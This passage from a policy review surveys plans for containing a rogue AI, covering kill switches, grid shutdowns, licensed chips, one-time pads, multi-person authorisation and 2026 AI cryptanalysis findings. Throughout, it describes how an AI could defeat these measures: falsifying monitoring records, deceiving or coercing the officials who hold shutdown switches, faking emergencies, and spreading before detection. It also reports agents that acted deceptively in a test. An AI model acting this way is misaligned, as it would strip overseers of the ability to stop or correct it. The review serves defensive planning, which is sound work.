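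Both would have to break into computers and stay there. That may be feasible, since a rogue AI's worldwide spread would presumably show that it can be done. The vermin would also have to keep changing to avoid removal, and a more capable rogue might adapt faster. A built-in off switch would let people remove the vermin afterwards, but the rogue might find and use it first, so Vermeer treats the switch as optional. Without one, the clean-up could be even slower than Conficker's, since that worm could not adapt.

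A hunter has to be capable enough to beat the rogue and still obey people, and Vermeer suspects that this may be impossible. But governments and companies could give the hunter whole data centres to run on, while the rogue would have to steal or buy computing power wherever it could. This important advantage might make up for some of the limits people put on the hunter. Vermeer calls AI tools highly speculative, but thinks they are more likely to work than the other two options.

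He suggests using AI tools first, then an internet shutdown, and a pulse only as the last resort. The order matters because each step would weaken the one before it. A shutdown would cut the networks the hunters need to reach the rogue's copies, and a pulse could destroy the data centres the hunters run on.

Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools may not work against an AI that has spread around the world, that governments need to plan and coordinate before a crisis, and that prevention is therefore especially important. The first conclusion covers only measures that would work everywhere, immediately and on one country's decision, which excludes most of the precise ones. The paper leaves out local power cuts, splitting networks into isolated parts, and any attempt to deter or persuade the AI. It also sets aside missile strikes on power stations and computing centres, because they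 would be hard to carry out worldwide. Vermeer says that the local measures are probably critical, and that where people can identify the target, cutting its power would be better than an electromagnetic pulse.

### Cutting the power

Cutting off one building's electricity is also harder than it sounds. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could do it both quickly and legally. They treat it as the last of six steps, to try only after the earlier ones have failed:

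| Step | Who would act | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the problem | Developer or customer | The AI hides what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely |
| Disconnect the AI and cancel its passwords | Developer or cloud company | It has accounts nobody knows about |
| Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running elsewhere |
| Shut down the building | Data centre operator | The operator refuses or nobody can reach it |
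| Order others to disconnect it | Network companies | They miss a connection, or the law is unclear |
| Cut grid power | Utility or government | Backup power keeps the computers running |

In one example, a medium-sized firm adapts an agent from a licensed model and runs it on rented computers. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and collects money from them as "consulting fees". It gives the firm false records, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong. The model's original developer has no control over the agent or the computers. Everyone could find the building that houses the computers, but getting a court order to shut it down would take time.

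In two recent events, backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. Diesel generators eventually run out of fuel, so cutting grid power and banning fuel deliveries would still shut the data centres down, but more slowly. The delay matters if the AI can move. Colgan and colleagues say that cutting the power is unlikely to stop an AI that can set itself up elsewhere faster than people can detect it and order a shutdown. They also point out that running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so many more sites could run it, and these sites are smaller and less conspicuous.

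If network companies were ordered to disconnect the AI, one missed connection might be enough to keep it online. If 20 companies each had an independent 95% chance of complying in time, there would be only a 36% chance that all of them did.

Narrower off switches already exist. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a Salesforce product that can stop a single request, one agent or a customer's whole account by blocking the credentials an agent needs. That should work on an agent that depends on a company's services, but not on one that has its own copy of the weights and a computer to run them on. In *AI Kill Switches*, Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026) therefore expect that stopping an escaped agent may take several broad switches controlled by different people or organizations. Whoever gave the order would have to know where the incident was coming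 from, which switch would stop it with the least damage, and whom to call.

Two US congressmen introduced a bill in July 2026 to let the government shut down rogue models in an emergency, according to Scroxton (2026), in *US government to consider AI Kill Switch law*. The British government rejected calls for a kill switch, Hale (2026) reported in September in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*. Colgan and colleagues complain that current proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out the decision. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, argues that even who decides remains dangerously unclear.

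### Matching the response to the incident

Gruetzemacher's May 2026 framework is an attempt to match these measures to incidents. Only incidents where people could still regain control, but at extreme cost, need a response plan. Where regaining control would be impossible, the useful work is to change infrastructure beforehand so that an AI could not put itself beyond reach, for example with safeguards that rely on physical limits.

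The framework separates accidents from deliberate resistance. In an accident, several AI systems might interact too fast for people to follow, much as trading programs can set off a market crash. An automatic circuit breaker can stop this, and people can reset it soon afterwards. A rogue AI would adapt to whatever people did, so the response has to escalate, and each measure has to stay in place until people verify that the threat is gone.

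Containment is aimed at five kinds of infrastructure: data centres, networks, robots, factories and power. An AI operating worldwide would need all five, but it might survive in one region with only some of them. Gruetzemacher groups responses into three classes by how much of this infrastructure people have to shut down.

| Class | Against a rogue AI | After an accident |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems | Automatic stops, human approval for further steps |
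| 1 | Shutting down or splitting networks, denying computing power | Emergency shutdowns across a country |
| 2 | Shutting down power and production, despite catastrophic harm | Coordinated shutdowns in many countries |

Class 0 covers any response up to the shutdown of a single building. The next step up is likely to be large, because an AI that has left its first data centre has probably spread to more than two or three. Responders should move up only if the incident threatens at least as much harm as the response would cause.

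For Class 2 this is a terrible choice, because losing power could cut off food, water and medical care for billions of people. Gruetzemacher would require extremely high confidence that the threat was real, but admits that nobody may be able to get it quickly. Counting lives alone would justify acting with much less confidence. Suppose a shutdown would kill 10 million people but had a 10% chance of stopping an AI that would otherwise kill all 8 billion. On average, the shutdown would save more lives than it took once the chance of a real threat passed 1.25%. However, governments that acted at that threshold would be wrong 79 times out of 80, and each mistake would kill 10 million people. A rogue AI could also exploit such a low threshold by faking an emergency to make people wreck their own infrastructure.

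The choice would be less terrible if a shutdown did less harm. Stockpiles of food, medicine and spare power equipment would help people survive it, and leaders who expected most people to survive would be more willing to order it. Gruetzemacher thinks these preparations could also deter an AI, since a threat to shut everything down is not credible if carrying it out would kill most of the people making the threat.

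### Why service has to wait

After containing the AI, people have to neutralise it before they restore the systems they shut down. If they reconnect everything while copies remain, even dormant ones, they face the same threat as before, but from an AI that has learned how they respond. Gruetzemacher recommends restoring systems first in a restricted "safe mode", so that people can check them before relying on them.

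The shutdown puts the people in charge under great pressure. Every day spent looking for copies adds to the harm it causes, and the last copies are the hardest to find. If people had to be 95% sure they had removed all 10,000 copies before ending the shutdown, it might last for years.

The framework allows a compromise. People could, for example, restore electricity but leave networks disconnected, or replace the most suspect equipment before reconnecting it. Hospitals and water pumps could then run while any surviving copies of the AI lacked the chips or connections they needed. This would contain the AI without eradicating it. Gruetzemacher accepts that recovery can begin on that basis, though it would be slower and more painful.

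The framework doesn't cover how to detect an incident or verify what is causing it. It also includes little on international cooperation, although a single country could not deal with an AI that had spread widely without either getting other countries' cooperation or violating their sovereignty.

### An attack without a name

RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise shows how much these omissions matter. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four sessions, held over two months from spring 2025, in which different groups played the US president's senior national security advisers. Seventeen of the 50 players were current or former government officials, including former deputy secretaries, and the rest were analysts from RAND and other organisations.

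At the start, the players heard that a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. There were reports of similar attacks around the world, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that AI agents were acting on their own, spreading through computer systems worldwide and taking over factories. The agents did not communicate, and nobody knew their goals.

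Identifying the attacker became central because the best responses to different attackers were incompatible. The players considered an attack by China an act of war, and in that case wanted to get forces ready around Taiwan. For an attack by terrorists, the players wanted a broad coalition that included China. A rogue AI would require rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks. Preparing for war with China in the first week could ruin the chance of getting its help a week later.

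The players found some measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots. But they did not know which systems were most vulnerable, or whether the government could shut them down. Many of the machines belonged to private companies, and foreign firms had made some of them. One group realised that the AI had probably compromised the telephone and data networks they would need to organise a response. All four groups wanted a back channel to China set up in advance for this kind of emergency.

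They also disagreed about whether to ask civilians to destroy machines that might be dangerous. Some feared that civilians would wreck equipment the country needed.

The exercise was easier than a real incident might be, because the players got a definite answer after a week. A real government might have to act without being certain, and a rogue AI could leave evidence that pointed to a foreign country. The week's delay is realistic, since about a week passed after Hugging Face shut out its intruders before anyone realised they were OpenAI's agents. If copies of an AI doubled every three days, there would be about five times as many after a week.

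### When to declare an emergency

A government that had identified a rogue AI might not know whether to treat it as an emergency. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear thresholds for an emergency response and no agreement on the best warning signs. They recommend that governments and developers define loss of control together, and that developers agree on escalation procedures and rehearse them. They also recommend that governments track computing resources and consider requiring companies to report incidents. They warn that containment may fail if an AI gains control of substantial resources before anyone notices.

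For *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, reviewed 130 works and drew out 12 scenarios. It compared how much harm each would do and how hard it would be to stop, then sorted them into "deviation", which does limited harm, "bounded" loss of control, which is very damaging but possible to contain, and "strict" loss of control, which ends in human extinction. Apollo separates the first two using an existing US government threshold for national-level events, so officials could start applying that distinction without waiting for a new definition.

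The scheme leaves out the case where an AI permanently rules a surviving population, which could not contain the AI but would not be extinct. Gruetzemacher's framework would class this case as impossible to recover from, which seems more useful for planning because containment has failed whether or not people survive.

Apollo Research recommends giving each AI system only the tools and permissions its task requires, especially in the military and critical infrastructure, which is advice the other plans mostly lack. Otherwise, it expects society to enter a "state of vulnerability", in which an AI has enough resources and access for a single malfunction to cause a catastrophe. Emergency plans would then have to work every time. An AI that controls a hospital's records and power supply is hard to switch off even if it has never tried to resist.

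*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) proposes a scale of warnings, from Level 0 for normal operation to Level 5, where controls have failed and few ways of containing the AI remain. Level 1 covers warning signs that appear only in research, and Level 4 includes measurable harm and evidence of deliberate concealment. The summer's incidents would be hard to place on this scale. OpenAI's agents were in a test, which suggests Level 1, but they acted deceptively, acquired resources and broke into a real company, which suggests Level 4. The scale is most useful if people decide how to classify such cases before the next one happens.

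### Chips that need a licence

All the plans so far require people to send a command to the AI's machines or to go and disconnect them. Licensed chips instead stop working unless somebody keeps authorising them. CNAS, another Washington think tank, proposed in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) that data-centre AI chips run only with a licence that the manufacturer or a regulator periodically renews. Some commercial hardware already works like this.

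Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, gives a detailed design, which puts thousands of small locks on each chip. Each lock controls some simple operation that the chip cannot do without, and follows the same procedure:

1. It generates a new random number, which the chip's owner sends to the authority that grants licences.
2. The authority uses a secret key to sign a licence for that number.
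3. The lock checks the signature and adds to its allowance of operations.
4. Each operation reduces the allowance, and the lock blocks further work when it reaches zero.

The allowance also starts at zero whenever the chip is switched on. Because the number is different each time, nobody can reuse an old licence. Ten thousand locks would take up about 0.5% of a large AI chip.

Here the attacker has to defeat a great many locks without damaging the chip, whereas attackers usually need only one way in. If a chip had 1,000 locks and each attempt to bypass one had an independent 99% chance of working, an attacker would get past all of them only about once in 23,000 tries. But if every lock had the same design flaw, one trick might open them all, so Petrie recommends putting several different designs on each chip.

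An attacker could steal the authority's secret key and issue unlimited licences, or destroy every copy of it and permanently disable the chips. Petrie suggests requiring several independent parties to sign each licence, and using different keys for different batches of chips. An attacker might also break the cryptography or secretly alter the chips' design at the factory. Licences would have to last for days, so that a network failure didn't stop every legitimate user. The AI could therefore keep using its chips for days after its last licence was issued. A deliberate internet shutdown that outlasted the licences would stop everyone's chips, unless people could deliver new licences by satellite or by hand.

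A bigger problem is that a rogue AI might be running on chips with valid licences. If it has taken over part of a cloud company's data centre, the company will keep renewing the licences without knowing that the AI is using the chips. The authority would have to work out which chips to refuse, or refuse them all and shut down the AI systems that hospitals and banks depend on. Petrie suggests that later designs could license particular models instead of whole chips, which would help a great deal.

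The locks would do nothing about existing chips or new chips made without them. CNAS estimated that developing the security would take 18 months to four years, and replacing older chips would take longer. If the world's stock of AI chips doubled every year and all new ones had locks, the old chips would make up only an eighth of the total after three years, but there would be as many of them as before. A million old chips could run 125,000 copies of a trillion-parameter model, at eight chips each.

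Petrie's design is meant to prevent the unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more, but a few copies of a large model need only a few dozen. Models small enough for laptops and television boxes don't need such chips. Licensing could therefore keep a rogue AI from growing very large, but probably couldn't keep it from surviving. That would be enough for containment as long as neither a few copies of a large model nor small models could do catastrophic harm.

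### If the AI knows where the switches are

An AI would need no special skill to find the people and infrastructure these plans depend on. The largest internet exchange points and the operators of the root servers are public knowledge, and so are the names of many people who write the plans. But the AI would also have to act on this information. If it knew that an engineer in Frankfurt could unplug a cable, for example, it would still have to prevent the engineer from doing so.

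An AI without robots or weapons would have to work through people. Colgan and colleagues point out that it could persuade, deceive or threaten those who would order a shutdown, or show them false data so that nobody saw a reason to order one. The AI could cause several failures that all look like bad luck. It might need to influence only a few officials, and it could start long before they knew there was an emergency.

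How well a plan works against an AI that tries to stop people from carrying it out depends on how many of them have to act. Suppose 20 people each hold a switch, and the AI has an 80% chance of stopping any one of them. The plan is almost certain to fail if all 20 have to act, but it has a 99% chance of working if any one of them is enough. Letting any one person trigger the shutdown also makes false alarms more likely. If each person had a 1% chance of acting by mistake in a given year, there would be an 18% chance of at least one unnecessary shutdown that year. That risk may be acceptable for a single data centre but not for a country's power supply.

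The 99% figure also depends on the AI having to stop each of the 20 people separately. If they all wait for an order over the same network, the AI only has to block or fake one message. They would be safer with instructions for what to do if they lost contact, like the letters carried on British submarines. Gruetzemacher suggests something similar for cases where nobody can reach the people in charge. Such instructions are also dangerous, because an ordinary network failure could look like the start of an attack.

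Licensed chips are unusual because killing the people who run the licensing system, or cutting off their communications, would not help the AI. Its own chips would stop when no new licences arrived. It would have to keep these people alive and working, and either deceive them or force enough of them to sign. Being able to find them would therefore be useful mainly for coercion.

Nearly all the plans work best before the AI has spread. Gruetzemacher describes a short "self-exfiltration window", in which a capable AI has escaped but still depends on a few identifiable computers. A Class 0 response could be enough at that stage, and shutting down one building would not require an agreement with China or an exchange of nuclear warnings.

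Responders can use the window only if they notice the escape. Axios reports that in a test, Anthropic's monitor had ten chances to catch each of 40 simulated attacks. It missed half of them all ten times and caught only eight every time. OpenAI's new rule requires staff to pause work unless they can quickly explain an alarm, but it doesn't help if an escape sets off no alarm.

Early evidence is also likely to be weak, so most early shutdowns would be unnecessary. But they would cost little compared with a catastrophe. Suppose that stopping a data centre for a day cost $10 million, and that one such stop in 1,000 prevented a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. On average, each stop would be worth 100 times its cost. But the data centre's owner would pay the whole $10 million, while nearly all the benefit would go to other people. The owner might well wait for better evidence unless a rule made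 beforehand required it to stop.

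## Safeguards that rest on physical limits

Most plans for stopping a rogue AI would work badly if it were much cleverer than the people carrying them out. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?* (2025), Vermeer and Heitzenrater look for defences that depend less on who is cleverer. They hypothesise that people can build reliable safeguards even against a superintelligence, because it would still face limits on computation, information and physical action. A good defence would slow an attack, increase the resources it needs and make it easier to notice, which would give people time to respond. Vermeer and Heitzenrater do not claim that any defence would be perfect.

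### What more intelligence does not buy

The hypothesis builds on a 2025 RAND working paper in which Edward Geist and Alvin Moon looked for things that no computer could do, however intelligent.

Some tasks take too much computation to be practical. A common type of encryption key is a string of 128 ones and zeros, so there are about 3.4 × 10^38 possible keys. A machine that tried a billion billion keys a second would need about 11 trillion years to try them all, and each extra digit in the key doubles the time.

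An AI also cannot work out a fact if nothing it can observe depends on that fact. If a door opens to a random code of 40 binary digits and locks permanently after ten wrong guesses, an AI that has never seen the code has about one chance in 110 billion of guessing it, however intelligent it is.

An AI can act physically only through a machine or a person in the right place. An AI on a server cannot turn a valve that has no motor, although it might persuade someone to turn it.

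AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* describes a related limit on prediction. In chaotic systems, tiny measurement errors grow until the forecast is useless, and quantum effects make some error unavoidable. If errors double every day, measurements a thousand times more precise extend the forecast by only about ten days. This limit would hinder any plan that relied on a long chain of exact predictions. People can also use chaotic systems to generate random numbers that no AI could predict.

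The limit on computation is the easiest to overestimate. *10 quick takes about AGI* points out that a proof that a type of problem is hard usually means that no method solves every case efficiently, and an attacker may only need to solve an easy case. Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, adds that an AI could obtain more computing power and that a small advantage in intelligence can have disproportionate effects. Neither point helps an attacker guess the door code, but the figure of 11 trillion years assumes that the attacker tries every key, and somebody might find a shortcut.

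### Alice, Bob and AIvan

Security engineers already use a four-layer method to turn such limits into working defences, and Vermeer and Heitzenrater apply it to superintelligence. Primitives are the building blocks, whose strength comes from mathematics or physics, such as an encryption method or a shielded room. Protocols specify how people combine them, for example who sends which key to whom. Practices add the real-world constraints that keep a protocol usable. A threat model states exactly what the attacker can do, and without one nobody can say whether a system is secure enough.

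Vermeer and Heitzenrater give an example in which Alice sends Bob a secret message that an AI called AIvan tries to read. They make AIvan more capable in steps, adding another defence each time, until AIvan can invent new physics.

| What AIvan might do | What Alice and Bob do | Why it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Find a key stored on a networked computer | Keep the key offline | AIvan has no connection to it |
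| Pick up faint signals from their electronics | Put the equipment in a metal enclosure, called a Faraday cage | Metal blocks most radio waves |
| Solve the problem behind ordinary encryption, perhaps with a quantum computer | Switch to post-quantum encryption | It uses problems thought to be hard even for quantum computers |
| Use mathematics or physics that nobody else knows | Use a one-time pad made from truly random numbers | The encrypted message contains no information about what it says |

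Each defence has drawbacks. A key in a safe is slower to use than one on a server, and a shielded room is little help if Alice leaves with an unencrypted copy of the message. Only the one-time pad still works if AIvan can solve every mathematical problem.

### How a one-time pad works

A one-time pad is a string of random digits as long as the message. Suppose Alice's message is 1011 and the pad is 0110. She compares them digit by digit, writing 0 where they match and 1 where they differ.

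| | Digits |
|---|---|
| Message | 1 0 1 1 |
| Pad | 0 1 1 0 |
| What Alice sends | 1 1 0 1 |

Bob has the same pad. He compares it with 1101 in the same way and gets back 1011.

AIvan intercepts 1101 but does not have the pad. If the pad was 0110, the message was 1011. But if the pad was 1101, the message was 0000, and if it was 0010, the message was 1111. Each of the 16 possible messages fits exactly one of the 16 possible pads, and all the pads are equally likely. If AIvan had already thought there was a 30% chance that the message was 1011, the interception gives it no reason to change its mind:

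P(message is 1011, given 1101) = (0.3 × 1/16) ÷ (1/16) = 0.3

AIvan could try all 16 pads in an instant, but would only get a list of every possible four-digit message. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, proved in the 1940s that the same is true for messages of any length. The encrypted text reveals the message's length but nothing about its contents.

AIvan could still do harm without reading the message. If the first digit tells Bob whether to attack or wait, AIvan can reverse the order by changing that digit before it reaches him. Alice and Bob can guard against this by using additional secret random digits to check each message, and this protection doesn't depend on any problem being hard to solve either.

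The pad works only if nobody uses it twice. Suppose Alice uses 0110 again to encrypt the message 0010, and sends 0100. AIvan can compare the two intercepted strings and get 1001, the same result as comparing the two original messages. It now knows where the messages differ, which can be enough to work out much of the text when they are longer. *planning to build a cryptographic box with perfect secrecy*, a LessWrong post, mentions that one-time pads failed in practice during the Second World War. In the best-known case, the Soviet Union issued some pages of its pads twice, and American codebreakers eventually read at least part of about 3,000 messages.

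Delivering the pad is a bigger problem, since Alice can't safely send it over a network that AIvan is watching. Storage is cheap, and a 64-gigabyte memory card holds enough random digits for 64 million messages of 1,000 characters. But somebody has to take identical cards to Alice and Bob, who must then keep them hidden and destroy each part after using it. Private communication between every pair of 100 command posts would require 4,950 different pads. Ordinary encryption became universal because it avoids these difficulties and lets two strangers agree on a key without meeting.

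### What AI found in 2026

That convenience depends on mathematical problems that people believe are hard, mainly because many experts have tried and failed to solve them. As late as April 2026, the investment firm Pebblebed wrote that serious people were mostly not worried about strong AI breaking cryptography.

Three months later, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two results from Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a candidate post-quantum standard for signing digital documents. The other improved an attack on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither affected any system in use. The work on HAWK took about 60 hours, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*.

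The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that anyone can check a complete attack like the one on HAWK by running the code, but a subtle improvement like the one on AES is harder to check. Even when a computer has verified the proof, an expert may have to check that it proves the right statement.

On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind some of the main post-quantum standards. One describes a new attack, and the other three support the security of some lattice systems. In its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the Cryptography Incident Review Group found that the attack did not break the US standards, but the group expected the attack to improve. NIST, the agency that sets those standards, said on 3 December that it remained confident in them.

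The more serious news came on 5 December, when Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that tests of their unreleased models had independently exposed flaws in some of the cryptography already used across the internet. The flaws are in the mathematics itself, so they have always existed, and they are unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies named no algorithms and are keeping their methods secret.

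US officials had referred to these discoveries three days earlier. In the *Joint Statement from ONCD, NSA, and CISA on Recent Advances* (2026), the White House's cyber office, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the country's cybersecurity agency saw no "immediate and widespread threat". But the NSA's own notice that day called the discoveries "a significant threat", as reported in The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026). The notice told operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum encryption, according to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*.

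The two assessments would be compatible if the weaknesses were real but few attackers could exploit them soon. Britain's NCSC also saw no immediate threat, but confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). Experts quoted in Geller (2026), *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but they too recommended switching quickly.

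A safeguard that depends on a problem being hard can therefore weaken when somebody has a new idea, even if everyone has used the safeguard correctly. Two companies made such discoveries separately, so a rogue AI of similar ability presumably could too, and it would have no reason to warn anyone. Anthropic and OpenAI say that the post-quantum standards rely on different mathematics without these weaknesses. That is a good reason to switch, but the claim is still a judgement about which problems are hard. No mathematical discovery could extract a message from a properly used one-time pad, because the encrypted text doesn't contain enough information to recover it.

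The difference matters most against a patient adversary, because an AI could store messages it cannot yet read and wait years for a better way to decrypt them. Switching to new encryption protects only the messages people send afterwards. If Alice and Bob used a pad and then destroyed it, AIvan would gain nothing by waiting.

Green, quoted by Willison (2026), thinks there could be no better time for AI to become good at breaking encryption, unless it undermines all the hard mathematical problems that encryption relies on. The world is already replacing its old encryption, and researchers can discard weak candidates before anyone depends on them. Otto (2026) concludes in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that being able to replace an algorithm quickly matters more than faith in any single algorithm. This seems right as long as the people replacing the algorithms learn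 of each weakness in time.

The discoveries also affect plans to make robots depend on human permission. Gruetzemacher suggests that robots should stop working unless people regularly send them a cryptographic authorisation, which their hardware would check. If the authorisation used digital signatures, an AI that broke the signature method could authorise its own robots. Each robot could instead store a list of random codes, one for each week. Ten years of 128-bit codes would take up only about 8 kilobytes, and no mathematics would help an AI guess the next one. But an AI that could read the robot's memory would have the whole list.

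### Making several people agree

People hold most secrets, and an AI might deceive, bribe or threaten them. Vermeer and Heitzenrater treat people as a "side channel", meaning a way to get round a defence without breaking it. They argue that persuasion is never certain to work and that each attempt might expose the AI, so important actions should require several people to agree.

The arithmetic of the one-time pad can enforce a rule that two people must act together. If Alice holds 0110 and Bob holds 1101, they can combine their numbers to get the secret code 1011, but neither can learn anything about it alone. Other schemes divide a secret among five people so that any three can reconstruct it.

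If an AI has an independent chance p of persuading each of n people, its chance of persuading all of them is p^n. With five people, the chances are as follows.

| Chance of persuading each person | All five must agree | Any three are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.03% | 6% |
| 50% | 3% | 50% |
| 80% | 33% | 94% |

The three-person rule is more practical because it still works when two of the five people are ill or unreachable, but it provides much less protection.

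Repeated attempts would weaken even the stricter rule. If an AI had a 50% chance of persuading each person and could try a new group of five every month, it would have an 85% chance of succeeding within five years. If the first person to refuse raised the alarm and others acted on it, the AI might get only one attempt. Refusing is therefore much more useful if people know whom to tell.

These figures assume that persuading one person doesn't make the others easier to persuade. An AI could show all five the same forged evidence, or impersonate the commander they all obey. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* raises the possibility of an AI reaching someone's close allies and nearly all the information that person sees. If there were a 10% chance that a single deception would convince everybody, the risk with five people would rise from 3% to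 about 13%. Adding five more people would reduce it only to about 10%. Choosing people who get their information from different places and can check it in person would help more.

Requiring everyone's agreement suits actions that people want to prevent, such as launching a missile, but not an emergency shutdown, because the AI could block it by stopping just one person. Under Gruetzemacher's proposal for power stations, people could shut a station down by hand, in a way that no cyberattack could block, but restarting it would take two people who had proved their identity on the spot.

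### What people have already defeated

Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory objects that people have already beaten many of these safeguards. The Stuxnet worm damaged machinery at an Iranian nuclear site that had no internet connection. Someone inside a Faraday cage can open it, and encryption fails if a user gives away the password. Barten sees no reason to expect these safeguards to stop a superintelligence when they have failed against ordinary people.

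Stuxnet is a strong argument against trusting existing systems, but a weaker one against the physical limits themselves. It probably entered its target site on a USB stick, and an AI would also need someone or something to carry its software in. The defence failed because people moved data across the air gap. Better procedures could make this rarer but probably not prevent it altogether.

Barten also points out that an AI might need to send very little data. A connection limited to 100 bits a second would take nearly 1,300 years to copy a 500-gigabyte model, but only 80 seconds to send a 1,000-character message to a human accomplice. Limiting a connection can therefore stop a large model from escaping through it while still letting the model persuade people.

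Securing a system also takes time, because people have to test it repeatedly and fix what they find. Barten thinks this could take years, which would be far too slow if AI suddenly became much more capable. The events of December support this objection. Anthropic and OpenAI knew about the weaknesses before almost anyone else, yet they don't expect to finish moving their systems to new encryption until the first half of 2027. They had previously planned to take several years. Many other organisations will presumably be slower, just as many never install ordinary software fixes.

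The hardest objection to answer is that there is too much to protect. An AI could hurt people by taking control of weapons, water supplies, food, nuclear power stations or self-driving cars. Barten imagines an AI that kills 1% of humanity and frightens the rest into submission. Suppose there were 10,000 sites where an AI could do that much harm, and each had a 99.9% chance of resisting it for a year. About ten would fail, and the chance that all held would be less than one in 20,000. With only 20 such sites, the chance that all held would be 98%.

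Even for the 20, it would fall to 82% over ten years. Protecting a short list of the most dangerous things, such as nuclear launch systems and equipment for engineering viruses, might still be realistic. The list would not include weapons that nobody has invented yet, and Barten considers this another serious gap.

Barten doesn't reject the approach. Safeguards like these would work against any AI, including one that a criminal or a government had deliberately made dangerous, whereas making one company's model safe would not stop another model from doing harm. Barten finds requiring several people to agree the most convincing safeguard, and would be encouraged if governments gave fewer people access to the most dangerous weapons.

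A version of the idea close to Gruetzemacher's survives these objections. People should first close off the attacks that would certainly work, so that an AI has to rely on ones that might fail or expose it. That could make a takeover harder to plan and less attractive to attempt, even if some of the remaining attacks would succeed.

### Keeping a secret and staying hidden

Alice's pad protects the content of her messages, but AIvan can still detect when she sent one and how long it was, and a few receivers may be able to locate her. American agents found Osama bin Laden by following his courier, without needing to read the courier's letters.

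A pad could make some of those journeys unnecessary. In the earlier courier example, a year of weekly messages carried a 23% risk of discovery. Delivering the pad on one memory card would carry a risk of only 0.5%, and the group could then send its messages by radio. But each transmission might reveal the group's position, so radio could easily be more dangerous than the courier.

Listening is much safer than transmitting. Intelligence services have long broadcast encrypted numbers on shortwave radio to agents abroad, because an ordinary receiver gives away very little about who is using it. People hiding from a rogue AI could get instructions the same way. If the station broadcast for the same length of time every hour and filled the gaps with random digits, the AI could not tell when there was a real message. But the listeners could not safely reply, and the transmitter would be easy to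 find.

An AI might also get what it wanted without learning the secret. If five people had to combine their parts of a code to shut something down, killing one of them would make the code useless. If any three parts were enough, the code would still work after two deaths, but the AI would need to persuade only three people to reveal their parts.
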